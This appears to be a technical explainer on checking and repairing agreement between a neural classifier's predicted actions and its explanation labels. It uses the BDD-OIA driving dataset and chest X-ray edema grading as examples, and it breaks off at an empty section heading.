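# Making a neural classifier's explanations agree with the action it predicts

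## How a classifier predicts an action and an explanation, and why the two can disagree

A neural classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a camera image, to one or more categories. Its outputs depend on many numerical weights, which training adjusts until the outputs match the labels people gave to a set of examples. Often the category is a decision, called the classifier's action, such as "stop" for a car or "severe" for a medical scan.

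Some classifiers output an explanation along with the action. In the simplest version, the designers write a fixed list of reasons, called explanation labels, such as "red light" or "road is clear", and the network marks each one as present or absent. Other models produce a free-text explanation, which is a sentence written for each case. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018) presents the BDD-X dataset, in which annotators described what a car was doing and explained why, mentioning things like rain, buses and road bumps. Labels are less detailed than sentences, but a simple rule can compare a label with an action.

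The predicted action and its explanation can contradict each other. For the same image, a driving model can output "forward" and mark "red light" as present. A reader can't tell from that output which of the two is wrong.

### The BDD-OIA dataset

The BDD-OIA (BDD Object Induced Actions) dataset illustrates the problem well. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*, built it from BDD100K, a large collection of dashboard-camera videos. They picked 22,924 five-second clips of busy streets, each with at least five pedestrians or riders and more than five vehicles, and paid crowd workers to annotate them. The experiments use only the last frame of each clip, with 16,082 images for training, 2,270 for validation and 4,572 for testing.

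Every image carries 4 action labels (move forward, stop or slow down, turn left and turn right) and 21 explanation labels. Xu and colleagues counted lane changes as turns because the videos contain few real turns. The classifier maps an image x to {0,1}^4 × {0,1}^21, with one 0 or 1 for each label.

Several actions can be 1 at once, since the vector records what the car could do, not what the driver did. If the car may either stop or move to the left lane, the vector is [0,1,1,0]. Papers differ on whether "forward" and "stop" can both be 1. *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction* (2024) reads [1,1,0,0] as permission to go forward or slow down, while *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) uses traffic rules under which "forward" and "stop" can never both hold. Annotators marked "forward" 12,491 times and "stop" 10,432 times, a total of 22,923, which is one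 short of the number of clips. They seem to have nearly always treated the two as alternatives, which supports the stricter reading.

The explanation labels name causes. A car parked at the kerb earns no label unless it bears on what the driver can do. Sorted by meaning, the 21 labels look like this:

| Action | Labels that favour it | Labels that rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Move forward | traffic light is green; follow traffic; road is clear | none of its own |
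| Stop or slow down | red traffic light; traffic sign; obstacle: car; obstacle: person; obstacle: rider; obstacle: others | none of its own |
| Turn left | on the left-turn lane; traffic light allows; front car turning left | solid line on the left; obstacles on the left lane; no lane on the left |
| Turn right | on the right-turn lane; traffic light allows; front car turning right | solid line on the right; obstacles on the right lane; no lane on the right |

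In the original table, Xu and colleagues list all six left-hand labels beside "turn left", and they state in the caption that the turn reasons explain why the turn is not possible. Judging by the labels' wording, that is true of only three labels on each side. For example, "solid line on the left" forbids a left turn, but "front car turning left" doesn't. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* and *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) both split the six labels into three that permit the turn and three that forbid it, and both require at least one permitting label and no forbidding label for a left turn.

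A program that checks agreement by counting every label in an action's row as support for that action would wrongly accept "solid line on the left" as a reason to turn left. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model* (Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this error by listing 33 valid pairs of action and reason. The list includes "obstacles on the left lane" as a reason to go forward, stop or turn right, but not to turn left.

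Some of the annotation counts that Xu and colleagues report for each label look odd. They list 5,255 for "obstacle: rider" but 233 for "obstacle: car", in scenes that average 11.8 vehicles, and 6,081 for "on the right-turn lane" but 154 for the left. Some numbers may be in the wrong rows, so it is safer not to rely on the counts.

The human labels also don't fully follow simple logical rules. Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, checked candidate rules against the real annotations and kept a rule only if fewer than 5% of images broke it. They found no rule for the 21 raw labels that the data supported. They then merged the labels into six broader concepts: red light, green light, pedestrian, rider, vehicle ahead and clear path. With these concepts, one rule for stopping worked: the car may go if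 it has a green light or a clear path and none of the other four concepts is present; otherwise it must stop. This rule matched the annotated stop label 97.1% of the time, so a classifier that reproduced the annotations perfectly would still break it on about 3% of images.

### Two heads on shared features

Most networks for this task have one body and two heads. The body turns the image into features, which are lists of numbers that summarise the scene. One head turns the features into 4 action scores, and the other turns the same features into 21 reason scores. Xu and colleagues use an object detector, then a selector that keeps the ten objects most likely to matter for driving. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Development and testing of an image transformer for explainable autonomous driving systems*, drop the object detector and have the network weigh all regions of the image, but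 they also end with separate branches for actions and explanations.

A sigmoid function converts each score to a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as a probability. The label counts as present if this number exceeds a threshold, which Hosseini Azad and colleagues set at 0.5. For each image, the network applies this test to each of the 25 labels separately, so it can output any of the 2^25 possible combinations, about 33.6 million.

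Training does not close the gap. Xu and colleagues minimise the loss

L = L_A + λL_E,

where L_A sums the errors on the 4 actions, L_E sums the errors on the 21 explanations, and λ sets how much the explanations count. Each term compares one output with its own human label. No term compares an action with a reason, so the pair "forward" and "red light" costs nothing beyond the two separate errors, if they are errors. Hosseini Azad and colleagues make a related complaint about earlier models: the reason head has no information about which action the network settled on, and so it cannot be explaining that action in particular.

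The same design is also used outside driving, in *Image Classification with Consistent Supporting Evidence* (2021). Its network has C + K outputs, one for each of the C possible classes and K pieces of evidence. Each output is a marginal probability, meaning the chance that one label applies, whatever the other labels are.

Applying a threshold to each marginal probability separately can produce an action with no explanation, even when every probability is correct. Suppose an image is blurred, and the car may go forward for exactly one of three reasons: the light is green (probability 0.3), there is moving traffic to follow (0.25), or the road is clear (0.25). Because only one of these can be true, the probability that the car may go forward is their sum, 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier predicts "forward" but none of the three reasons.

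If "forward" and "obstacle: car" can never both be true, their true probabilities add up to at most 1, so they can't both exceed 0.5. A network that outputs both labels at a threshold of 0.5 has therefore overestimated the probability of at least one, or has learned from images on which annotators marked both. If engineers lower the threshold for rare labels, even accurate probabilities can produce a contradiction. For example, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 both pass a threshold of 0.3.

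*InAction* (Jing, Xia and colleagues, European Conference on Computer Vision, 2022) describes a scene for which the network of Xu and colleagues predicted "forward" and gave two reasons, "traffic light is green" and "obstacle: car". Jing and colleagues object that nothing in the model shows how those reasons lead to that action. The green light is a reason to go, but the car is a reason to stop. The car may have been far enough ahead to ignore, in which case the obstacle label was wrong, or close enough to make the action dangerous, and the output alone doesn't show which. Whether the action and explanation disagree also depends on whether the rule for agreement requires just one supporting reason or forbids any opposing one.

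### Agreement, correctness, plausibility and faithfulness

A "good" explanation can mean one with any of at least four different properties. An explanation can have some of them without the others, so one that fits the action may not be good in every sense.

An explanation agrees with an action if the pair satisfies a stated rule. For example, "red light" agrees with "stop" under any sensible rule. Agreement is easy to test because the check does not use the image, but for the same reason it cannot show that the action or the explanation is correct for that image.

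An output is correct if it matches the world, or in practice the human labels. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the action and explanation agree but the explanation is wrong. A model that mistakes pedestrians for red lights will still correctly stop for them, since both call for the same action. Given a picture with a pedestrian and no red light, it outputs "stop" and "red light".

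An explanation is plausible if a person finds it convincing. Jing and colleagues object to the label "obstacles on the right lane" as a reason for not turning right, because whether it justifies the action depends on how far away the obstacles are and exactly where they stand. If an annotator marked that label, a model that outputs it scores as correct, but a driver looking at a distant parked van may still find it a poor reason.

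Faithfulness is the degree to which the explanation reflects what produced the action. Suppose a car is behind another car at a red light, and the network outputs "stop" and "red light". When someone covers the front car's brake lights but leaves the traffic light in view, the predicted action changes to "forward". This shows that the network predicted "stop" because of the brake lights. Its explanation was unfaithful, even though it agreed with the action, was correct, and would have seemed plausible to most people.

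The two-branch design does not guarantee that the explanation reflects how the classifier chose the action. An engineer could delete the explanation branch after training without changing any action, because the classifier doesn't use the explanation to predict the action from the image. The explanation may still be faithful, since both branches may draw on the same features.

An explanation can also be correct when it disagrees with the predicted action. For example, the network might output "forward" and "red light" for an image that shows a red light. This disagreement is useful because it is the only visible sign that the car is about to run the light. A system that restored agreement by deleting the explanation would remove that sign without correcting the action.

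An action and explanation that agree with each other can still disagree with the human labels. Jing and colleagues show a scene with a white vehicle ahead, for which both their model and that of Xu and colleagues output "obstacle: car" and "stop". The pair is consistent and looks sensible, but the annotators had not marked "stop", so the action counts as an error.

### Precision, recall, F1 and coverage

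Measuring any of this takes a few standard quantities, and five invented images are enough to show them.

| Image | Correct action and reasons | Output action and reasons | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | forward: green light, follow traffic | forward: green light | yes |
| 2 | stop: red light, obstacle: person | stop: red light, obstacle: person | yes |
| 3 | forward: green light | forward: green light, obstacle: car | depends on the rule |
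| 4 | stop: red light | forward: red light | no |
| 5 | stop: traffic sign, obstacle: rider | stop: red light | yes |

Across the five images, the model predicts 7 reasons, of which 5 are correct. Precision is the share of predicted reasons that are correct, here 5/7, or 0.71. Recall is the share of all correct reasons that the model predicts. The images have 8 correct reasons in total, so recall is 5/8, or 0.63. A model that predicts few reasons tends to have high precision and low recall, while one that predicts many tends to have the opposite.

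The F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), and is low if either one is low. Here it is 0.67. Another option is to compute F1 for each label and average the results. Seven labels occur in the example. "Green light" and "obstacle: person" score 1, "red light" scores 0.8, and the other four score 0, for a mean of 0.40. The mean is lower than 0.67 because a label that occurs once counts as much as a common one.

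Xu and colleagues' network reaches an overall F1 of 0.734 on actions but only 0.422 on explanations, and the mean F1 over explanation labels is 0.208. Jing and colleagues reran the released code and got 0.705 for actions and 0.501 for explanations, a smaller gap in the same direction. Given this gap, many disagreements are probably a right action with a wrong explanation, though the reverse can happen, as in image 4. The two heads also seem loosely coupled, since training on both tasks improved the action score but barely changed the explanation score, which was 0.422 with both tasks and 0.418 with explanations alone.

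Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system still gives an output. If the system withholds its output for image 4 because the action and the reason clash, coverage drops from 100% to 80%. If it also withholds its output for image 3, coverage drops to 60%. Withholding outputs can raise or lower the other measures. Leaving out image 4 alone lowers the precision of the reasons from 5/7 to 4/6, because the one reason given for that image was correct. With images 3 and 4 both left out, recall is 3/6 if only the answered images count and 3/8 if all five do.

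A system that detects a disagreement can change the explanation or the action until they agree, or it can reject the output and leave the case to a person or a fallback. Designers can also build the network so that the two agree from the start.

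## Strict and lenient rules for agreement

Published rules for agreement differ in strictness, so the same output can pass one and fail another. Let y be the action and z the list of reasons, with z_k = 1 if the classifier marks reason k as present and z_k = 0 otherwise.

### Compatibility and sufficiency

Wang, Liao and colleagues, in *Image Classification with Consistent Supporting Evidence*, start from two lists for each action, both written by experts. The list I1(y) holds the reasons that are incompatible with y, and I2(y) holds the reasons that directly support it. The action and the reasons agree if they meet two conditions:

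- Compatibility: z_k = 0 for every reason k in I1(y).
- Sufficiency: z_k = 1 for at least one reason k in I2(y).

A reason can also be in neither list. It may still tell the reader something useful, but it has no effect on the test.

Wang and colleagues apply the definition to pulmonary edema, a build-up of fluid in the lungs. The classifier grades a chest X-ray from 0 to 3 and marks seven findings as present or absent.

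| Grade y | Findings that support it, I2(y) | Findings incompatible with it, I1(y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | none | all seven |
| 1, mild | vascular congestion; hilar congestion; peribronchial cuffing | the four findings of grades 2 and 3 |
| 2, moderate | septal lines; interstitial abnormality | the two findings of grade 3 |
| 3, severe | air bronchograms; parenchymal opacity | none |

The right-hand column follows from the middle one. A finding is incompatible with a grade if it supports a higher grade:

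I1(c) = union of I2(c′) over all c′ > c.

Findings of a lower grade don't count against a higher one. Symptoms get worse as pressure in the blood vessels rises, and radiologists grade an image by the findings typical of the most severe stage. A patient with moderate edema can have both enlarged veins (vascular congestion) and septal lines, which are short parallel lines at the edge of the lung. Enlarged veins are therefore compatible with a grade of "moderate", while septal lines count against "mild" because they show that the disease has progressed further.

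An output of "severe" with septal lines alone passes the compatibility test because no finding can be incompatible with the highest grade. It fails the sufficiency test because the classifier has marked septal lines, which support "moderate", but neither air bronchograms nor parenchymal opacity.

Together, the two conditions are stricter than "at least one" makes them sound. Seven findings can form 2^7 = 128 combinations, of which 7 agree with "mild", 24 with "moderate" and 96 with "severe". The remaining combination has no findings and agrees with no grade. Every other combination agrees with exactly one grade, the highest that any of its findings supports, so a classifier passes only if it outputs the grade that a reader would work out from its findings.

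The definition has a gap when there are no findings. Since I2(0) is empty, no finding can support "no edema", so the definition, read literally, always rejects that grade. Yet Wang and colleagues give "no edema" with no findings as an example of a consistent output. The sensible reading is that sufficiency doesn't apply to an action with an empty list of supporting reasons, and a programmer has to code that exception explicitly. The BDD-OIA driving labels mostly avoid the problem because they include "road is clear", a positive reason for going ahead when nothing is in the way.

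### Requiring only one of the two conditions

A designer can make the rule more lenient by dropping one condition and keeping either compatibility, which forbids contradictions, or sufficiency, which requires support.

An explanation can pass either compatibility or sufficiency and fail the other, so neither rule is a more lenient version of the other. "Severe" with septal lines alone passes compatibility but fails sufficiency. "Mild" with hilar congestion and septal lines passes sufficiency because hilar congestion supports the grade, but fails compatibility because septal lines contradict it.

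Which condition accepts more outputs depends on the lists. For "severe", compatibility accepts all 128 combinations of findings and sufficiency accepts 96. For "mild", compatibility accepts only 8 and sufficiency accepts 112.

Each condition also has a loophole when used alone. A classifier that never gives a reason always passes compatibility, and one that marks every reason on every image always passes sufficiency if the action has at least one supporting reason. A high agreement rate under either condition therefore means little without the precision and recall of the reasons.

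### Matching a template

Another kind of rule compares the whole explanation with a fixed pattern. Nanda, Ali and colleagues, in *Unifying model explainability and robustness via reasoning labels*, give every class a template, which lists the reasons that should be present. In their example, the template for "panda" is animal, paws and spots, and the template for "bus" is tires, seats and engine. Let r^y be the template of class y, written as 0s and 1s over all R reasons. The prediction and its reasons agree if

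(1/R) · Σ_i 1[z_i = r_i^y] ≥ t,

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The left side is the share of reasons on which the explanation and the template match, and the user chooses the threshold t between 0 and 1.

At t = 1, the rule requires all six reasons to match. "Panda" with animal and paws but no spots matches on five of the six, or 0.83, so it fails at t = 1 but passes at t = 0.8. "Panda" with seats and engine matches only on the absent tires and scores 0.17. Lowering t can let more outputs pass but never makes a passing output fail.

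The formula counts a reason that is absent from both the explanation and the template as a match, which inflates the score when the list of reasons is long. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Nanda and colleagues use 182 reasons, of which 20 belong to each class. An empty explanation matches on the other 162 and so scores 0.89. At t = 0.9, the lenient setting they tried, an explanation passes with two of the 20 expected reasons and no wrong ones. If two classes share no reasons, the complete template of one scores 0.78 against the other, so at t = 0.75 a prediction of "dog" would pass with an explanation made up of every reason for "airplane". Because a high threshold can still be very lenient, the score of an empty explanation is a useful minimum to compare it with.

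### Five driving outputs under each rule

The differences are easier to see in a driving example. Three of the BDD-OIA explanation labels support "forward" and six support "stop". In the rules that Bortolotti and colleagues use, "stop" excludes "forward", so the reasons that support one action are incompatible with the other. The table below uses these lists, with I2(y) as the template for matching.

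| Output | Compatibility only | Sufficiency only | Both | Full match (t = 1) | Overlap, t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| forward: green light, follow traffic, road is clear | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass (9/9) |
| forward: green light, obstacle: car | fail | pass | fail | fail | pass (6/9) |
| forward: no reasons | pass | fail | fail | fail | pass (6/9) |
| forward: red light | fail | fail | fail | fail | pass (5/9) |
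| stop: red light | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail (4/9) |

Jing and colleagues criticised the output that pairs "forward" with a green light and a car. It passes only under sufficiency and the overlap rule.

In the last two rows, the overlap rule scores "forward" because of a red light higher than "stop" because of a red light, so no value of t accepts the sensible output and rejects the dangerous one. Using all 21 labels doesn't help, as the scores just rise to 17/21 and 16/21 because the 12 turning labels match by being absent.

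A template treats reasons as attributes that all hold at once, the way a panda has both paws and spots. But a car usually stops for only one or two of the six possible causes, so a correct explanation differs greatly from the full list.

The number of explanations a rule accepts is a rough measure of its strictness. The nine labels can form 512 combinations. For "forward", sufficiency accepts 448 of them, the overlap rule at t = 0.5 accepts 256, compatibility accepts 8, sufficiency and compatibility together accept 7, and a full match accepts 1.

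These results depend on the lists, and the list for "stop" is debatable. A driver is right to stop at a green light for a pedestrian, but the lists above make "green light" incompatible with "stop". The six-concept rule of Song and Hoehndorf handles this case better, because a pedestrian means "stop" whatever the light shows. Under this rule, "stop" resembles the severe grade of edema, which is compatible with evidence for the milder grades. The rule also makes stopping the default, so "stop" needs no stated reason, though it is still incompatible with a green light when that is the only concept present.

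### Where the rules come from

Experts wrote the lists for edema and most of the rules for driving. A larger example is *ROAD-R* (2022), which adds logical requirements to a dataset of driving videos with 41 labels for road users, what they are doing and where they are. *Spatiotemporal Event Graphs for Dynamic Scene Understanding* (2023) reports 243 requirements, developed from a set that people wrote by hand. Of these, 214 state that two labels can't both be true, which is a form of compatibility. Only two consist entirely of positive labels, one of which requires a scene to contain at least one road user. The other 27 mix positive and negated labels, for example "if something is crossing, then it is a pedestrian or a cyclist". Experts seem to find it easier to list what can't happen than everything that could justify a label.

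A knowledge base can replace some of this work. Nanda and colleagues take their templates from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts. For each class, they collect relations such as "is a", "has a" and "used for", rank them by ConceptNet's score and keep the top 20 or 60. This takes little effort, but the reasons describe the class rather than the image. The template for "dog" includes "bark", which no photograph can show, and every picture of a dog gets the same template even if the paws are out of frame. A network can learn to output "bark" only by recognising dogs, so the label adds little to the prediction it should explain.

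General facts also have exceptions. *GLUECons* (Rajaby Faghihi, Nafar and colleagues, 2023), a collection of tasks for testing neural networks under logical rules, includes about 4,000 implications between facts from ConceptNet. One is that "is a bird" implies "can fly", which is false for penguins.

Training data can supply the rules without any human-written reasons. *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness via Machine-Checkable Concepts* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2020) defines a concept for a group of classes as whatever those classes share and the others lack. The classes cat, dog and zebra form seven such groups, including "cat and dog but not zebra". The same overlap formula then compares the detected concepts with those of the predicted class. However, these concepts are hard to interpret. The concept shared by cats and dogs might be paws, a lack of stripes or some mixture,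 so a person who sees it in the output learns little about why the network chose "dog".

Designers can also check hand-written rules against data, and the tolerance they choose for violations affects which rules they keep. According to *Spatiotemporal Event Graphs for Dynamic Scene Understanding*, the ROAD-R team dropped requirements that the human labels broke, even where the labels were wrong, so a single labelling error can remove a correct rule. The 5% limit that Song and Hoehndorf set protects correct rules from occasional labelling errors but also keeps rules with real exceptions.

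### How the rules fail

Some rules have exceptions. For example, ambulances may cross red lights in an emergency. Bortolotti and colleagues handle this by adding a variable for "emergency" and switching to a different set of traffic rules when it is true. This works for exceptions that someone has foreseen. Wang and colleagues treat their conditions as probabilities, because experts who say "incompatible" often mean "incompatible most of the time". They measure incompatibility as the average number of incompatible reasons per output, so an output with three contradictions counts as worse than an output with one. They base their training penalties on the same idea.

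Song and Hoehndorf analyse what happens when a rule is wrong. A hard rule removes every combination of concepts that breaks it. A soft rule only lowers the combination's score, which they define as

exp(−β Σ_j λ_j v_j(c)).

Here c is a combination of concepts, v_j(c) is 0 if c satisfies rule j and at most 1 if it doesn't, λ_j is the weight of that rule, and β sets the strength of all the rules together. With β and λ_j both equal to 1, a combination that fully breaks one rule keeps 37% of its score.

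Their example is a rule that a red light and a green light can't both be on. At a real junction they can, if the lights are for different lanes, and ROAD-R has separate labels for the light on the car's own lane and for other lights. The hard rule gives this scene a probability of zero, whatever the camera shows. Song and Hoehndorf prove that errors in soft rules have a limited effect. If the errors change the total penalty on each combination by at most ε, each combination's log-probability changes by at most 2βε. But when Song and Hoehndorf deliberately added a wrong soft rule that favoured a particular mistake and raised its weight, the model's concepts shifted towards that mistake.

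A list of supporting reasons may leave out the real cause. Xu and colleagues give the example of a broken tree limb in the road and suggest adding such cases to the list over time. Until then, a car that rightly stops for the limb may have no label to justify stopping. The label "Obstacle: others" covers this case but tells the reader very little. Wang and colleagues note that some findings are too rare to include, so a correct grade may have no direct evidence. A missing reason makes sufficiency reject good outputs. It can't make compatibility do so, but it can make compatibility accept bad outputs, because the list has no label for the reason against the action.

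A BDD-OIA output can contain several valid actions, such as "stop" and "turn left", with the reasons "obstacle: car" and "front car turning left". If the designer copied the approach used for edema and treated support for one action as an objection to another, the rule would reject this output, although a blocked lane is a common reason to move left. The designer therefore has to mark a reason as incompatible with an action only when the two really conflict. The designer must also decide whether one supporting reason is enough for the whole output or whether each action needs its own. If "obstacle: car" is the only reason given, the output passes the lenient rule but fails the strict one, because no reason supports the turn.

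**Reasons against an action.** Suppose a classifier predicts "forward" and gives the reasons "green light" and "solid line on the left". The solid line is a reason against turning, which is harmless and informative here, so the output passes both compatibility and sufficiency. A rule that requires a full match with the template for "forward" would reject the solid line as an extra reason.

A rule that counts reasons against an action may also need to cover actions that the classifier did not output. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, write the rule for left turns as an implication: if at least one reason permits the turn and no reason forbids it, the output must include "turn left". For example, a classifier might output "stop" with the reasons "red light" and "on the left-turn lane". This output meets Wang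 and colleagues' definition, because the red light supports stopping and the lane doesn't contradict it. But it breaks the implication, because the stated reasons permit a left turn that the classifier left out. The output "turn left" with no reasons satisfies the implication, whose "if" part is false, but fails sufficiency. A designer who wants to catch both errors needs the implication to hold in both directions.

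### Choosing a rule

Requiring both compatibility and sufficiency suits tasks with a short, nearly complete list of reasons, such as grading edema or deciding whether a turn is possible. The reader can then expect every predicted action to come with at least one stated reason for it and none against it.

Requiring only compatibility is safer when the list has many gaps, or when the action is a default such as "no edema" that needs no positive evidence. Requiring only sufficiency suits labels that record everything visible in a scene, since these will often include reasons both for and against an action. But it is a poor rule for "forward", because an output that reports a green light would pass even if it also reports a pedestrian in the road.

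Template matching suits tasks in which each class has stable attributes, such as recognising animals or vehicles. Requiring a full match is realistic only if the network detects those attributes reliably. If the attribute list is long and the detector is noisy, a threshold below 1 is more practical, provided it is well above the score of an empty explanation. Free-text explanations have no fixed list to compare, so designers test whether the text entails the prediction.

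One system can use different rules for different actions. Wrongly accepting "forward" can cause a collision, while wrongly accepting "stop" more often causes a delay. Needless braking is also dangerous on a fast road, but in city traffic a system can reasonably require both conditions for "forward" and only compatibility for "stop".

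## Repairing a disagreeing output at inference

At inference, when a trained classifier runs on new inputs, a program can check each output against a rule and edit the action or the reasons until they agree. This doesn't change the network, so it also works for a company that can't retrain its model.

Most repairs need the probability p(y) of each action y, the probability p_k of each reason k, the list I1(y) of reasons that contradict y, and the list I2(y) of reasons that support y. The repairs differ in what they may change.

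Suppose a car must either stop or go. The action head gives "stop" a probability of 0.55 and "go" 0.45. The reason head gives these probabilities:

| Reason | Probability | Action it supports |
|---|---|---|
| red light | 0.4 | stop |
| pedestrian | 0.3 | stop |
| green light | 0.8 | go |
| clear road | 0.6 | go |

Each reason is incompatible with the action it doesn't support. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier outputs "stop" with the reasons "green light" and "clear road". Both contradict the action, so the output contains no reason that supports it.

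### Keeping the action and editing the reasons

The simplest repairs trust the predicted action. **Deletion** has two steps:

1. Take the action y with the highest probability.
2. Mark every reason in I1(y) as absent.

In the example, deletion removes both reasons and leaves "stop" with no explanation. The output now passes the compatibility check but fails the sufficiency check. If the action is wrong, deletion also removes the disagreement that could have revealed the error. Deletion requires negligible computation because the program processes each reason only once.

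**Addition** fills the opposite gap:

1. Take the action y with the highest probability.
2. If no reason in I2(y) is present, mark the most probable one as present.

This gives "stop" with "red light", "green light" and "clear road", which passes sufficiency but fails compatibility. Addition takes as little computation as deletion, but it can add false reasons. The classifier gave "red light" a probability of only 0.4, which means it rated the light more likely absent than present. If the real cause isn't on the list, addition will still give a red light or a pedestrian as the reason. A designer can set a minimum probability for added reasons, but some actions will then have no explanation.

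A program can also do both, deleting first and then adding, which in the example gives "stop" with "red light". This satisfies the strict rule for every action that has at least one supporting reason on the list, but it combines the two failures. The reader sees a consistent explanation and cannot tell that the classifier gave a green light twice the probability of a red one, so engineers should at least log the original output.

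Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Factor Graph-based Interpretable Neural Networks*, built a more elaborate repair that edits the reasons, called AGAIN. Their classifier predicts the reasons first and then predicts a category from them. AGAIN gives each rule i a weight w_i between 0 and 1 and scores an explanation by

exp(Σ_i w_i ψ_i),

where ψ_i is 1 if the explanation and the category satisfy rule i and 0 if they don't. It divides this by the sum of the scores of all possible explanations, which gives a probability. If the probability is too far below the highest one possible, AGAIN flips the reasons that raise the weighted total most. It then feeds the corrected reasons back into the category predictor. Li and colleagues let explanations break some low-weight rules, because even normal explanations rarely satisfied all of them.

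Tests of AGAIN used photographs of birds with small added disturbances that corrupt the explanation without changing the category. Under the strongest disturbance of a kind absent from training, an ordinary model scored 39.4 for satisfying the rules and AGAIN scored 92.1. AGAIN also got 93.9% of the reasons right, compared with 79% to 82% for models that had trained on disturbed images. The repair gave no such advantage on clean images, where AGAIN got 97.5% of the reasons right and the other models got between 96.8% and 98.2%.

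AGAIN assumes that the first predicted category is right, which suits attacks that target only the explanation. But the classifier predicted the right species for only 62.5% of the clean images. When the predicted species is wrong, the rules shift the explanation towards that wrong species.

### Choosing the most probable pair that agrees

**Joint decoding** may change the action as well as the reasons:

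1. List every pair of an action y and a set of reasons z.
2. Discard the pairs that break the rule.
3. Score each remaining pair by p(y) · Π_k p_k^(z_k) · (1 − p_k)^(1 − z_k), which multiplies the probabilities of everything the pair marks as present or absent.
4. Output the pair with the highest score.

Two actions and four reasons make 2 × 2^4 = 32 pairs. Six of them satisfy the strict rule:

| Action | Reasons | Score |
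|---|---|---|
| go | green light, clear road | 0.0907 |
| go | green light | 0.0605 |
| go | clear road | 0.0227 |
| stop | red light | 0.0123 |
| stop | pedestrian | 0.0079 |
| stop | red light, pedestrian | 0.0053 |

The top score is 0.45 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.0907, so joint decoding changes "stop" to "go".

Each extra reason doubles the number of pairs, so listing them all soon takes a lot of computation. Under the strict rule, when there is one action per input, the program can instead run the delete-then-add repair once for each action and compare the scores. This works as long as the threshold is 0.5, because the repair then finds the most probable explanation that agrees with each action.

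More complicated rules, such as those that also link reasons to each other, need a solver. Integer linear programming finds the best whole-number solution to a linear objective under linear constraints. Let a_y be 1 if the output contains action y and 0 otherwise. The program maximises

Σ_y a_y log p(y) + Σ_k [z_k log p_k + (1 − z_k) log(1 − p_k)]

subject to three constraints:

- Σ_y a_y = 1, so there is exactly one action.
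- a_y + z_k ≤ 1 for every reason k in I1(y), which is compatibility.
- a_y ≤ Σ z_k over the reasons in I2(y), which is sufficiency.

The designer leaves out the last constraint for actions that have no supporting reasons.

Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia (2024), in *Improving Neural-based Classification with Logical Background Knowledge*, study this kind of decoding for any rule in propositional logic. The problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every case. But when the links between labels are nearly tree-like, the time grows only in proportion to the number of labels. Training doesn't use the rule, so engineers can change it without retraining.

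Ledaguenel and colleagues prove that joint decoding never makes a fully correct output wrong, as long as the true labels obey the rule. Thresholding each label separately at 0.5 gives the most probable combination of labels. If that combination is correct, it obeys the rule, so it is still the most probable one after the program discards combinations that break the rule. In their experiments on handwritten digits and two sets of labelled photographs, joint decoding raised the share of images with every label right at all network sizes, though the gain shrank as the networks grew.

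This guarantee covers only outputs in which every label is right, so a repair can make the action worse without violating it. Suppose the truth in the stop/go example is "stop" with "red light". The original output had the right action but the wrong reasons, and the repair made the action wrong too. The guarantee doesn't apply because neither output was completely right. It also fails where the human labels break the rule, as some do in BDD-OIA.

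### When joint decoding turns "stop" into "go"

The reversal in the example depends heavily on the rule. The strict rule allows "stop" only if the program marks both "green light" and "clear road" as absent, although the classifier predicts that both are probably present. For "stop" to win, the action head would have to give it a probability above 0.9. Under Song and Hoehndorf's rule, a red light or a pedestrian requires a stop whatever else is present. The highest-scoring output that stops is then "stop" with "red light", "green light" and "clear road", which scores 0.0739. "Go" still wins with 0.0907, but a probability above 0.6 for "stop" would reverse the result.

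The score also multiplies the outputs' probabilities as if the outputs were independent. In practice, one mistake in the shared features can affect several outputs, and related labels count the same evidence more than once. In the example, the best "go" pair scores 7.4 times as high as the best "stop" pair. If the designers added a second label that meant "green light", also with a probability of 0.8, the ratio would rise to 29 without any new evidence from the image.

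The annotated labels are not independent of one another. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) shows two BDD-OIA images in which pedestrians are crossing the street. Annotators marked the pedestrian label only in the image where pedestrians were the sole reason to stop, and not in the other, which also had a red light. The presence of one cause can therefore make the label for another less likely, even when both are visible.

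Some models drop the independence assumption. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes earlier designs that predict concepts one after another and others that use a covariance matrix to represent how concepts vary together. Joint decoding can use such a model's joint probabilities instead of the simple product, but the shortcut of repairing each action separately may then miss the best pair.

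Joint decoding also depends on calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, the labels to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time. If held-out images show that "green light" is correct only 60% of the time when its score is 0.8, then with the corrected probability, joint decoding favors "go" over "stop" by a factor of 2.8 instead of 7.4. A calibration error in the action head can change the chosen action. If "stop" were correct 92% of the time when its score was 0.55, joint decoding would keep "stop".

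Even with perfect probabilities, choosing an action requires weighing the harm of each error, because a wrong "go" is usually worse than a wrong "stop". The three "go" pairs in the table hold 87% of the total score and the three "stop" pairs hold 13%. If the independence assumption held, these would be the probabilities that each action is right, given that the action and explanation must agree. Stopping has the lower expected harm if a wrong "go" is more than 6.8 times as harmful as a wrong "stop". Most people would set that ratio far higher for a pedestrian crossing.

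A designer can account for these harms in the choice of action, or let joint decoding change "go" to "stop" but never the reverse. Both methods can keep "stop" in the example, but the best explanation that agrees with it is "red light", which is probably false according to the classifier. For a car, taking the safe action is more important than making the explanation match, even if the disagreement stays visible.

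### Joint decisions across separate models

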